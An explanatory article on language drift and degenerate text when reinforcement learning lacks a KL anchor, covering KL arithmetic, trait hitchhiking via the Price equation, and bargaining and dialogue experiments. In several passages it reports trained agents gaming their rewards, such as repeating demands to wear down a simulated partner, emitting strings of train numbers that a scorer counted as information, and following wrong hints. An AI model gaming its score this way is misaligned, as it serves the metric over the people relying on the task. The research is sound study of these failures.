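# Language Drift and Degenerate Text in Reinforcement Learning Without an Anchor to the Pretrained Model

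## The pretrained model as a starting distribution, and what an anchor is

Language drift is the departure of a language model's text from natural language, in form, meaning or use, while the model's reward stays level or rises. It occurs during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, the text receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Researchers have seen it in programs that learned to bargain or translate with each other, and more recently in the written reasoning of models from 2025 and 2026. A related failure is degenerate text, which is repetitive, incoherent or meaningless but still earns a high reward. It appeared in early work that trained models on learned scores for sentiment and summaries. The risk of both is greatest when nothing in the training keeps the model close to its pretrained state,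 which it reached by learning to predict human writing.

### Text as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^113 different sequences of 24 tokens, nearly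 all of them gibberish.

Pretraining sets the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of human text, much of it from the web. The resulting pretrained model continues text in the style of its sources. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced what look like calendar entries. The passage wanders, but each piece of it is recognisable English of a kind found on websites.

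Researchers call the pretrained model a prior, a term from Bayesian statistics for the distribution one holds before seeing the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the word literally. For them, the pretrained model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the right result of training is the prior updated to fit that evidence. Their argument applies only to training that includes a penalty for moving away from the prior. Most authors use the word more loosely, to mean the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to possible outputs.

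A low probability does not by itself make an output strange. If each token of an ordinary 30-token sentence has a probability of about 0.1, the whole sentence has a probability of about 10^-30. A low-prior output is one that the pretrained model is very unlikely to produce even compared with other text of the same length, such as English words in an order that no speaker uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that language models usually give every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, though the probability of a sequence can be extremely small. The prior therefore usually rules out no output entirely, and whether a low-prior output appears after later training depends on how far that training raises its probability.

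Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, engineers often train the model to imitate a set of chosen examples. Ziegler's team, for instance, trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books before their experiments on style. Engineers then usually measure how far reinforcement learning moves the model from this later version, which they call the reference model. Because the reference model also learned from text written by people or other fluent models, it can serve as the prior when measuring drift.

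### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. At each training step, the policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates the next round of outputs.

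The update is usually computed with a policy gradient. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, which subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the update pushes the right answer's probability up with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer's probability down with a weight of 0.25. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

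The reward applies to the whole output, so every token in a well-scored output gets the same upward push, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score. These accidental pushes tend to cancel over many samples, unless an odd phrase happens to appear more often in successful outputs than in failed ones. The training outputs also come from the policy itself, so it never receives a reward for a sentence it doesn't generate, whereas a model that imitates human examples can learn from sentences it would never have written.

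In the cases of drift, the reward comes from one of three sources. One is the result of a game that agents play. Two programs bargain over a set of objects and are scored on the deal, or they translate a sentence into a second language and then into a third and are scored on the final translation. The wording of their messages affects the reward only when it changes the result.

A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score outputs. Ziegler's team showed people a book excerpt with four possible continuations, asked them to pick the most "positive and happy" one, and trained a network to predict their choices. The network's score became the reward. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for that task. Such a score depends on the wording, but the network learned from choices between more or less fluent samples written by a pretrained model, so its score for very different text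 is a guess.

The newest of the three sources is a checked answer, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, or RLVR. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the output, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match. For code, a set of tests checks the output. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text is not checked.

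### Measuring how far a policy has gone

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under P and its probability under Q, with each output weighted by its probability under P. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when P and Q are identical.

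Suppose the next word is either a certain word or some other word. The prior gives the certain word a probability of 1%, and after training the policy gives it 50%. The KL divergence from policy to prior is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99), which is 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats. The divergence from prior to policy is 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. The two results differ because the averages use different weights, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people in the field often call it one.

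The choice of direction matters most when the policy favors outputs that were very unlikely under the prior, because only the divergence from policy to prior grows much as the prior probability shrinks. If the word's prior probability is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and the policy's is still 50%, the divergence from policy to prior rises to 6.21 nats, while the divergence from prior to policy barely changes, reaching 0.69. The divergence from policy to prior is also easier to estimate in training, since one can sample from the policy and compare the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. Lambert reports that KL penalties on the reward most commonly use this direction, and the figures that follow use it too.

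The per-token divergences add up over a sequence, so a policy that averages 1 nat per token is 30 nats from the prior after a 30-token sentence. Since e^30 is about 10^13, a typical sentence from this policy is about ten trillion times less probable under the prior than under the policy. A policy could also produce only one class of the prior's outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If that class made up a fraction p of the prior's outputs, the divergence would be exactly ln(1/p), so 30 nats corresponds to a class that appears about once in ten trillion samples from the prior.

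Real training runs with a KL penalty have stayed much closer to the pretrained model. Ziegler et al. aimed for 6 nats on a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 nats on a sentiment task, both over 24-token continuations. That is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. By the same calculation, these targets correspond to classes containing about one sample in 400 and one in 22,000. Human judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the pretrained model's in 86% and 88% of cases, respectively. A policy can therefore move a fair distance from the pretrained model, as measured by KL divergence, and write better as a result.

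### Anchors, starting points and step limits

An anchor is any part of training that pulls the policy back toward the pretrained model or toward human text. The best-known anchor is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from a reference model. Another is to continue next-token prediction on human-written text during reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. Both count as anchors because they pull toward a fixed target throughout training.

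Nearly all reinforcement learning on language models starts from pretrained weights, but an objective that counts only reward does nothing to pull the policy back toward the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy under such an objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on several if they tie, whatever the starting model. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search covered every possible sequence. Actual runs stop well short of this optimum, which describes unlimited training, and where they stop depends a good deal on where they began.

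Limits on the size of each update do not anchor a policy to the pretrained model, because they restrict only how far it moves from its previous version. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the current batch of outputs. Once the ratio leaves a band, typically from 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm removes the incentive to push it further. As Qi and colleagues explain, the purpose is to control how far an update moves the policy from the one that generated the data. The updated policy then generates the next batch and becomes the new reference, so a token whose probability has just risen by a fifth may rise by a fifth again. *TROLL* (2025) replaces the ratio with a strict bound on KL divergence at every token, but still measures that divergence from the previous policy.

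An anchor and a step limit sometimes differ only in their reference model. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the step limit as a KL penalty with the same form as an anchor, typically with the previous policy as the reference. With the pretrained model as the reference, the same expression becomes an anchor. The term "trust region" can refer to either. It traditionally means a region around the current policy, but *From Approximation to Emergence* applies it to the penalty that ties a policy to its fixed reference.

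The step limit may also have no effect. Lambert points out that many runs take a single gradient step per batch, so the new and old policies are still identical when the algorithm compares them, and no clipping occurs. Any remaining restraint must then come from the KL penalty. He reports that several 2025 reasoning-model projects, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped that penalty as well. Their runs were longer than earlier ones, and rewards based on checked answers seemed less prone to overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher score still means better output.

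People disagree about whether a policy trained without an anchor can end up far from human text. One argument is that it cannot reach extreme behaviour, because it learns only from outputs it already produces with some regularity, and a behaviour it never tries is never rewarded. Lambert supplies the premise when he explains why reinforcement learning tends to erase fewer of a model's earlier skills than imitation does. The samples are outputs the model is already likely to produce, so each update stays near the current distribution. Others point to cases of language drift, in which models that began by writing ordinary language came to write text that their starting versions would almost never have produced. On this view, staying near the current distribution does not keep a policy near the pretrained model, because each update changes which outputs are likely and the next update starts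 from there. How much these cases prove depends on how improbable the drifted text was at the start, and on whether many small updates, rather than some other feature of the training, caused the drift.

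## How many small updates move a policy far from its starting point

Whether small steps can take a policy far from the pretrained model is partly a matter of arithmetic. The arithmetic is simplest for an idealized update that no real training run performs exactly. Suppose every possible output x has its own probability, which the trainer can adjust separately from all the others, and suppose the trainer knows the reward r(x) of each one. An update with step size η then sets

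p_new(x) = p_old(x) · exp(η · r(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

This formula follows from limiting the size of each update. Korbak and colleagues showed that when a KL penalty of weight β ties a policy to a fixed reference model, the best policy gives each output its reference probability times exp(r(x)/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Replacing the fixed reference with the previous policy and writing η for 1/β gives the idealized update. With a fixed reference, the exponent stays at r(x)/β throughout training, but here the exponent relative to the starting policy grows with every update.

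To see how it grows, divide the formula for one output x by the formula for another output y. Z cancels:

p_new(x) / p_new(y) = (p_old(x) / p_old(y)) · exp(η · (r(x) − r(y)))

The logarithm of the ratio on the left is the log-odds of x against y. Each update adds η · (r(x) − r(y)) to it. If the rewards stay the same, k updates add a total of k · η · (r(x) − r(y)).

Suppose an output starts with a probability of one in a million and all other outputs earn the same, slightly lower reward, so that each update adds 0.1 to the output's log-odds. The log-odds start at ln(0.000001/0.999999), which is about −13.8. The output's probability is 0.015% after 50 updates and 2.2% after 100. It reaches 50% after about 138 updates and 90% after 160. Someone reading samples from the policy would notice very little for the first 80 updates, then see the output take over during the next 80.

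The number of updates an output needs to reach even odds depends on the logarithm of its starting probability, so an output that starts ten times rarer needs only 23 more updates. An output that starts at one in ten trillion needs about 300.

Each of these updates is small in KL divergence, the measure that step limits use. The divergence between one policy and the next never exceeds about 0.00125 nats as the token's probability rises to 50%, and the 138 divergences add up to roughly 0.025 nats. The final policy is still 6.2 nats from the starting one, as in the earlier example of a word that goes from one in a million to 50%, because the divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. Within PPO's band, a token whose probability rises by a fifth with every batch also goes from one in a million to 50% in 72 batches.

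### One round of selection against many

A single round of picking the best of n samples from the pretrained model can multiply an output's probability by at most n. Suppose the highest-scoring output has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled. A trainer repeatedly draws 1,000 samples, keeps the best of each batch, and trains the model to reproduce these winners. Each batch has about a 0.1% chance of including the rare output, so the retrained model produces it about 0.1% of the time.

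Suppose that in each round the trainer draws pairs of samples from the current model, keeps the better one of each pair, and retrains the model until it exactly matches the distribution of winners. Let F(s) be the probability that a sample from the original model scores s or less. The better of two samples scores s or less only if both do, which has probability F(s)². The retrained model therefore scores s or less with probability F(s)², and the next round squares this to give F(s)⁴. After k rounds the probability is F(s) raised to the power 2^k, the same as for the best of 2^k samples from the original model.

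Twenty rounds are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 1,048,576 samples. Although no round more than doubles its probability, the output that started at one in a million reaches 0.1% after ten rounds, 3.2% after fifteen, and 65% after twenty.

### What a finite batch contains

Both calculations assume that every output contributes to every update in proportion to its probability, however small. Real training uses only the rewards of outputs that the policy has actually produced. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question, which makes 12,800 answers over 100 updates. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in such a run.

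The same paper includes a simulation of what happens to an answer that the policy never samples. The policy is a table with an adjustable score for each answer to each question, and it is trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with its group's average. Because the differences from the average add up to zero within a group, an answer that the policy didn't sample keeps the same score. Averaged over many batches, the update to an answer's score is proportional to how often the policy produces that answer. A one-in-a-million answer would get an average update about a million times smaller than in the idealized formula.

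If a language model stored a separate number for every possible output, its policy would almost never reach low-prior text in practice. The exact formula fails for rare outputs, and the 138 updates in the example would become millions.

A language model has no such table. Its weights produce the probabilities of all outputs at once, and a change made because of one output alters many others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, start from the observation that a reasoning model almost never writes exactly the same answer twice, and ask what training on one answer does to another. To a first approximation, training on answer j changes the log-probability of answer i by

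η · A_j · K_ij

where A_j is the reward signal attached to answer j and K_ij is a number they call the coupling between the two. It is the dot product of two gradients, each of which gives the direction in weight space that most increases the log-probability of one of the answers. If the two directions largely agree, rewarding j also raises i. If they oppose each other, rewarding j lowers i.

Huang's team measured this on correct solutions to mathematics problems written by Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A second model sorted the solutions by method. Coupling was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. The probability of a solution can therefore rise even if no batch ever contains it, because similar solutions earned rewards.

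They also prove, under assumptions about learning rate and answer length, that GRPO and two related methods eventually put nearly all probability on one group of coupled answers. The theorem covers only the groups, or ways of answering, that exist when reinforcement learning begins, so it does not directly support the idea that a way of answering absent from the early samples can take over.

Drift in wording probably depends most on the coupling between single tokens. Suppose a reply has ten places where English needs an article, and the pretrained model omits the article at each place 5% of the time. If the omissions are independent, a reply with no articles at all has a probability of 0.05^10, about one in ten trillion, which is too rare for a training run to sample. But a batch of 128 such replies has 1,280 of these places and contains about 64 single omissions.

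If omitting articles brings a slight advantage, for instance because the reward includes a small length penalty, each batch provides plenty of evidence of that advantage. Suppose each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of omission at all ten places. After 60 updates, the policy omits an article 95.5% of the time, and the probability of a reply with no articles has risen from one in ten trillion to 63%. This takes about a fifth of the updates that would be needed if the reply were reinforced as a single output, and the policy doesn't need to have produced such a reply beforehand.

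In this example, the length of the text hardly slows the policy's drift, because all ten places change together. The rarest single step sets the limit. Training can easily make a policy omit an article more often if it already does so 5% of the time, but it can't easily teach the policy to use a word that the pretrained model would put in a given place once in ten billion tries. Fairly rare tokens still get sampled in long outputs, though. If each of 128 replies runs to 300 tokens, an update covers 38,400 draws, and a token with a one-in-a-million chance at every position appears about once in 26 updates.

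The figure of one in ten trillion assumes that each article is dropped independently, so it probably understates the starting probability of the article-free reply. A language model continues a text in its existing style, so a reply that has dropped two articles is more likely to drop a third. The policy therefore probably moved less far than the figure implies, which makes the drift easier to explain.

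How much a low starting probability holds a pattern back depends on such details. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents a toy model in which training on more varied tasks makes up for the low starting probability of a pattern of reasoning, in this case the model thinking about its reward. On a log-log plot of starting probability against task diversity, the boundary between the pattern dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold cut in starting probability therefore requires multiplying task diversity by a fixed factor, which is much more demanding than the 23 extra updates in the idealized formula. A reader noted in a comment that the result requires updates made on one task to carry over to others, so it also depends on coupling. Whether patterns of reasoning couple as readily as habits of wording is a separate question.

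### Where the push comes from

In the examples so far, the reward favors the change. A length penalty favors short forms, and a reward model that overrates cheerful phrases favors those phrases. Each update then pushes in the same direction, and the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of updates. Different training runs with the same reward should drift in similar ways, because the reward, not chance, determines the direction.

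A policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward. An agent that bargains over books and hats may earn the same points whether it writes "I would like the two books" or "two books me", so long as its partner reacts in the same way. Pretraining made the first phrasing far more likely, but without an anchor, later updates do nothing to keep it that way. Each update may then raise or lower the probability of a phrasing depending on which samples happen to be in the batch.

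Random changes accumulate slowly. If each of 138 updates moves the log-odds by 0.1 in a random direction, the typical net movement is about 1.2, compared with 13.8 if every update moves them in the same direction. Moving 13.8 by chance would take around 19,000 updates. Chance alone can shift the balance between two forms that started out about equally likely, but it is a poor explanation for a policy that abandons ordinary grammar within a few hundred updates. A likelier cause is spillover, in which the policy learns something useful and the same weight changes also damage its wording. Because the damage doesn't lower the reward, no update repairs it.

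Text can also change in a third way. A habit of wording that does nothing for the reward may still become more common as the reward rises, because whatever makes an output good also tends to produce the habit. Soubki's team compares this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

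### The Price equation and traits that hitchhike

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait in an evolving population changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation for a model in training, where the population consists of prompt-output pairs.

Let s be a score for how much of a trait an output shows, and let T be the average of s over the policy's outputs. Let ω be the ratio of an output's probability after an update to its probability before. The new average is then the old policy's average of ω · s. Since the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after, the old policy's average of ω is exactly 1, and subtracting the old T leaves a covariance:

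change in T = Cov(ω, s)

If an update tends to raise the probability of outputs that show the trait, the trait becomes more common. The reward affects the equation only through ω. The full equation has a second term for cases where the update changes the score of an unchanged output. Evolutionary biologists call the covariance term selection and the second term transmission.

Suppose a policy answers 40% of its questions correctly, and the word "wait" occurs in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 18% of answers overall. An update raises the share of correct answers to 50% without changing how often the word occurs within either group. In the equation, correct answers then have ω = 1.25 and wrong ones ω = 0.83. The covariance is 0.02, so the word now occurs in 20% of answers, although the reward did not depend on it.

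In this example, if training only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones, the rate of "wait" would stop at 30%, its rate among right answers, once the policy answered everything correctly. The rate can rise further only if the updates also favor right answers with the word over right answers without it. Coupling can cause this, because the weight change that makes right answers more likely may also raise the word's probability directly. A moderate initial correlation with reward is therefore not enough to make a habit appear in nearly every output.

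Soubki's team checked the equation in three settings. One was a tabular simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality of each answer determined its chance of a reward, and some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. This is the clearest evidence that a trait can spread without affecting the reward. It isn't evidence about outputs that are unlikely under the starting policy, since every answer started with a probability of one in 16, and a trait that no answer had could not spread at all.

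In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint saying that another person had suggested one of the options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in different runs, and a control had no hints. The researchers measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it, compared with when the hint named a different wrong option. By the end of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the hint had almost no effect in the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs.

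Soubki's team counts hint-following as a hitchhiking trait because the reward function has no term for it. That label is debatable, because the training favored the habit directly. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time and the hint was right half the time, so a model that was bad at arithmetic earned more reward by copying the hint. The experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can teach something other than arithmetic, and it is more like the length penalty than the foxes' ears.

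In the last experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active only some of the time. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school arithmetic problems for 20 updates and followed 15 features. Initially, five were positively correlated with the reward, five negatively, and five hardly at all. The researchers froze the layers that determine the features' values, so the transmission term was zero. The positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. Most of this movement was over by the third to fifth update, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The run included a small KL penalty toward the starting policy, which may partly explain why the features stopped moving so early.

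The estimates from the equation followed the measured changes closely. In the hint experiment the two differed by less than 0.033 at the end, on a measure where 1 would mean that the hint always decided the answer. For the features, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.98. Because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any update, this agreement shows only that one can estimate its terms from a reasonable number of samples. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting method rather than a forecast, since the covariance at one update doesn't determine the covariance at the next.

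The covariance also doesn't separate the reasons an output became more probable. It can be the same whether the reward favored a trait or the trait rose alongside something else. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for separating these causes by measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it empirically across RL pipelines and models. They focus on misaligned behavior, where they think qualitative arguments have dominated so far and measurement would give the different sides something to compare. Language drift could be measured in the same way.

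Sampling also limits how well the equation can measure drift. Soubki's team scored 2,048 answers per update in the hint experiment. A habit that appears once in a million answers would almost certainly be missing from that sample, and its estimated covariance would then be zero whatever the true value. The equation can track a habit once it is common enough to sample, but it would usually miss the stage when an unusual form first becomes more common.

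The transmission term is zero for any property measured from the text alone, such as missing articles, because the same text always gets the same score. It can be nonzero for what a message means to its reader. When two agents train together, the listener changes as well as the speaker, so the same sentence can come to trigger a different action.

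## Language drift between agents trained to cooperate or bargain

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups studied what happens to language when agents train on the result of a game. In these games, any signal that leads the partner to the right action gets the same reward as an English sentence that does so. The agents were small networks that started with no language, or with a narrow one learned from human captions or dialogues.

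### Agents that started without a language

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which might require another agent to move to a certain place, and all agents shared one reward. At each step an agent could emit one of up to 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Emitting a symbol incurred a small penalty, and a further penalty discouraged the use of many different symbols.

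The agents settled on separate symbols for landmarks, actions and individual agents, and combined them into short messages. The symbol for "go" typically came first, because the listener could set off before learning the destination. When a world had only one landmark, the agents didn't develop a symbol for it. Mordatch and Abbeel calculated the gradient of the reward directly through a differentiable simulation instead of using a policy gradient, so their result is evidence about what the reward favors more than about how policy gradients behave.

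Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, did use a policy gradient, and got less orderly codes. Their game had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other, the questioner, knew which two attributes to find out, such as colour and shape. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds, and the questioner then named the two values. Both agents gained 1 point for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

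With 64 symbols available to each agent, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. The pairs 14–31 and 40–1 both stood for a red, filled triangle. The agents got every training object right but only 25.6% of the unseen ones, for which they had no code. Cutting the vocabularies to 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols raised that figure to 38.5%, though the second symbol of an answer still meant nothing without the first. Each symbol took on a stable meaning only after the researchers cut the answer vocabulary to 4 symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. Accuracy on unseen objects then reached 74.4%.

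All three codes earned a perfect score in training, so the agents had no reason to prefer the one most like natural language. These games show that a task reward does not lead agents learning from scratch toward natural language, but they don't show whether it makes a fluent agent move away from it. An agent that starts out in English already has words that work, and a new code helps only if its partner learns it too.

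### Drift of form, meaning and use

Natural language, in the definition of drift, means what people would write, or would understand, in the same situation. The condition that the reward stays level or rises excludes training runs that simply collapse. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift and proposed a way to detect each:

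- Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. They measured it by the log-probability of the messages under a language model.
- Semantic drift is a loss of literal fit between a message and the thing it describes. They used the log-probability under a model that also sees the image.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between how a person interprets a message and the interpretation on which the speaker relies. They estimated it by subtracting the success rate of human listeners from that of the speaker's training partner.

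The researchers used a guessing game in which a speaker sees two similar clip-art scenes, one of which is the target, and sends a message. A listener sees the same two scenes and picks one. Both agents get +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. Most of the speakers had first learned to caption such scenes from human descriptions. The researchers then trained the speakers on the reward in different ways, each with a listener that was also learning, and afterwards tested the speakers with people.

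| Speaker | Success with training partner | Success with people | Average log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from scratch | 98% | 50% | not given |
| Captioning only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captioning, then reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Captioning, then reward, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Captioning and reward at once | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reward only chooses among 20 captions | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

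The speaker trained on reward without a KL penalty is the clearest example of structural drift. One of its messages began "it is camping" and then repeated the last word over and over. Its partner still picked the right scene more often than before, but people did much worse.

The drift was severe, but the value of −442 is a poor estimate of how rare such text was at the start. The speaker's messages could run to 25 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,685. A model that gave every word the same probability would score a 25-word message at about −197 in natural logarithms. The language model therefore gave these messages a lower probability than a uniform model would, which suggests that it was overconfident about text unlike its training data. The training also included an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping word choices varied, so the game was not the only influence on the wording.

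Semantic drift was subtler. Lazaridou's team proposed the method in the last row of the table, which keeps the captioning model frozen and uses the reward to train only a second component that chooses among 20 of its captions. One variant produced "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground, which the researchers interpreted as a shift in the meaning of "tree". The sentence is good English, and people who played with this variant still found the target 81% of the time, more often than with the captioning model alone.

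To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou's team let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the partner agent 88%. When it also trained the image-processing layers of both agents, the partner rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, yet the partner chose correctly. The team suggests that the two agents had come to use the sentence for something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or a darker image, which could not be detected from the text alone.

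Training with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions helped some of the speakers. It raised the KL-penalized speaker's success rate with people from 69% to 75%. The speaker trained only on captioning still did better, at 78%, so in this game reinforcement learning could make a speaker worse at talking to people even with an anchor and a fixed partner.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

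Researchers had already used a fixed partner to address the best-known case of drift. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook's AI laboratory to divide five to seven objects between two players. Each player had private values for the objects, totaling 10 points. If the players reported different deals, or gave up after ten turns, both scored 0. The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues from paid crowd workers playing the game. The workers reached a deal in 80% of the dialogues and averaged 6.0 points.

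A recurrent network then learned to imitate these dialogues. It had no broader pretraining, so its prior covered only the English people used to bargain over books and hats. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Lewis and colleagues had one copy of this network negotiate against another. The learner's reward was the points it won minus a running average of earlier results. A policy gradient then raised or lowered the probability of the words it had written, with more weight on words near the end. The researchers report that updating both copies led to divergence from human language, so they froze the partner. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one imitation update on the human dialogues, which served as an anchor.

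The trained agent beat the imitation agent 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. The imitation agent lost to people by more, 4.7 to 5.8, but earned more points than the trained agent did. The trained agent reached a deal with people in only 67.3% of dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent. The agents trained for reward tended to repeat a demand in new words every turn, which worked on the simulated partner but drove people to walk away. The researchers also tried having agents simulate how the conversation might continue before choosing each message. With this planning, the agent trained with reinforcement learning beat people 4.6 to 4.2 but reached a deal in only 57.2% of dialogues.

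The language of the trained agent changed little. Its perplexity on held-out human dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86, or about 0.07 nats per word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5.47 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues add that even this rise need not mean worse English, because an agent that bargains differently will also say different things. They found something close to pragmatic drift when they combined reinforcement learning with planning. The agent would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. They attribute this to the human dialogues, where messages that began this way came near the end and rarely met with further bargaining.

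The severe drift that made this work famous occurred in the version where both agents learned, which the paper covers in one sentence with no figures. Fortune (2026) gives an example of the shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else", meaning the speaker would take three objects and leave the rest. According to Fortune, nobody shut the experiment down in alarm. The researchers changed the settings because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, which fits the paper's account of the frozen partner, and their work continued. In 2017, however, the *Telegraph* reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented a language, and other outlets suggested that the company had acted out of fear. Dhruv Batra, a co-author, called the coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

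WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) gives a different account. In it, a technology correspondent says Facebook ended the program because the bots had failed to negotiate, which is hard to believe given the published scores. The article also reports Batra's more useful remark that the researchers had included no reward for speaking as a normal person would.

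### Training the choice of message instead of the words

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, argued that the problem comes from reinforcement learning treating every word as a separate action. They divided the agent into two parts. The first reads the conversation and picks a code of ten variables, each with 20 possible values. The second, the decoder, writes a reply from the code. Both parts learn from human dialogues, and then reinforcement learning adjusts only the first, leaving the decoder's weights fixed.

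They tested this "latent action" method on the Facebook bargaining task and on MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 service dialogues on subjects such as train bookings. In MultiWoz, the reward depended on whether the replies supplied the information the customer had asked for.

| Task and method | Perplexity on human text, before and after | Task result, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, word by word | 5.23 → 8.23 | 3.75 → 7.61 points |
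| Bargaining, latent actions | 5.35 → 6.14 | 2.65 → 7.27 points |
| MultiWoz, word by word | 3.98 → 17.11 | 61.0% → 79.1% success |
| MultiWoz, latent actions | 4.05 → 5.22 | 57.4% → 79.2% success |

In the bargaining task, the word-by-word agent ended up with five distinct replies for all 200 test scenarios. It had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. The latent-action agent increased its distinct replies from 58 to 202. In MultiWoz, the word-by-word agent produced strings of train numbers, days and places because the scoring program counted these as information supplied.

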